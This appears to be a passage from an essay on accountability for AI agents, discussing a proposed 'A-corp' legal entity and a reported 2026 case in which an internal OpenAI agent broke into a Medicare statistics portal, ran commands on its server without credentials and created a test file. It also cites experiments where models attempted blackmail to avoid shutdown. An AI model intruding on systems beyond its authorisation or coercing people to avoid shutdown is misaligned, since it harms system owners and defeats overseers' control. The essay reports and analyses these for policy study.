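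Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every official act would need a digital certificate traceable to the owners. The AIs would depend on the A-corp's money and computing power, so they would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear. Over time, the surviving A-corps should each behave like a single agent, with coherent goals, and respond to legal penalties.

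The certificate is most useful where the other party can insist on seeing it, as with a contract or a loan. An agent that breaks into a network has no reason to present one, so the investigator would again have to compare logs. An owner could also put very little money into an A-corp, leaving a victim with little to claim. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss legal mandates.

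Their case for thick identity also assumes that agents pursue goals over time and respond predictably to penalties. They cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. This behavior suggests that models can pursue goals nobody gave them, but it does not show that a fine would deter them. Many current agents own nothing and stop after one task. Liability for what these agents do still depends on finding a person or company to hold responsible.

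### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Knowing who operates an agent may settle little about accountability, as an intrusion in Australia in June 2026 shows. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

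Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

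| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
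| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

OpenAI found the incident in its own records, during a review begun after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so no investigator had to trace an address to find the operator. Australia could not have started a trace, because its systems had not detected the intrusion. Whether the agents used a home address, a VPN or a signed request would have made no difference until someone noticed the intrusion.

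OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so thin identity was complete once its security team had matched the agent's actions to the portal. The government could also easily find the company. Yet OpenAI's email came at least 29 days after its internal record and 83 days after the intrusion. OpenAI knew what had happened before the people entitled to ask about it knew there was anything to ask.

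It was clearer who had done it than what OpenAI owed the government and how soon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay in reporting the incident, as Cyprus Mail reports, and raised Australia's concern with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence in its September email. In a later statement, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it said that its models "took actions we did not intend". This does not explain why the company took a month to report an incident it had already documented.

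Ministers judged the incident quickly, but their tone differed. Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor. Most of the practical response came from the government, which set up a taskforce and a rapid review, began a forensic investigation, and planned to move the portal's data to a better-protected platform. The incident also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

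Services Australia also had to account for its own conduct. It had missed the intrusion, and news of OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Senator Fatima Payman requested the records, and the minister for government services released almost 100 pages on 23 November. Information Age drew on those pages for its timeline, including the date by which OpenAI had documented the intrusion.
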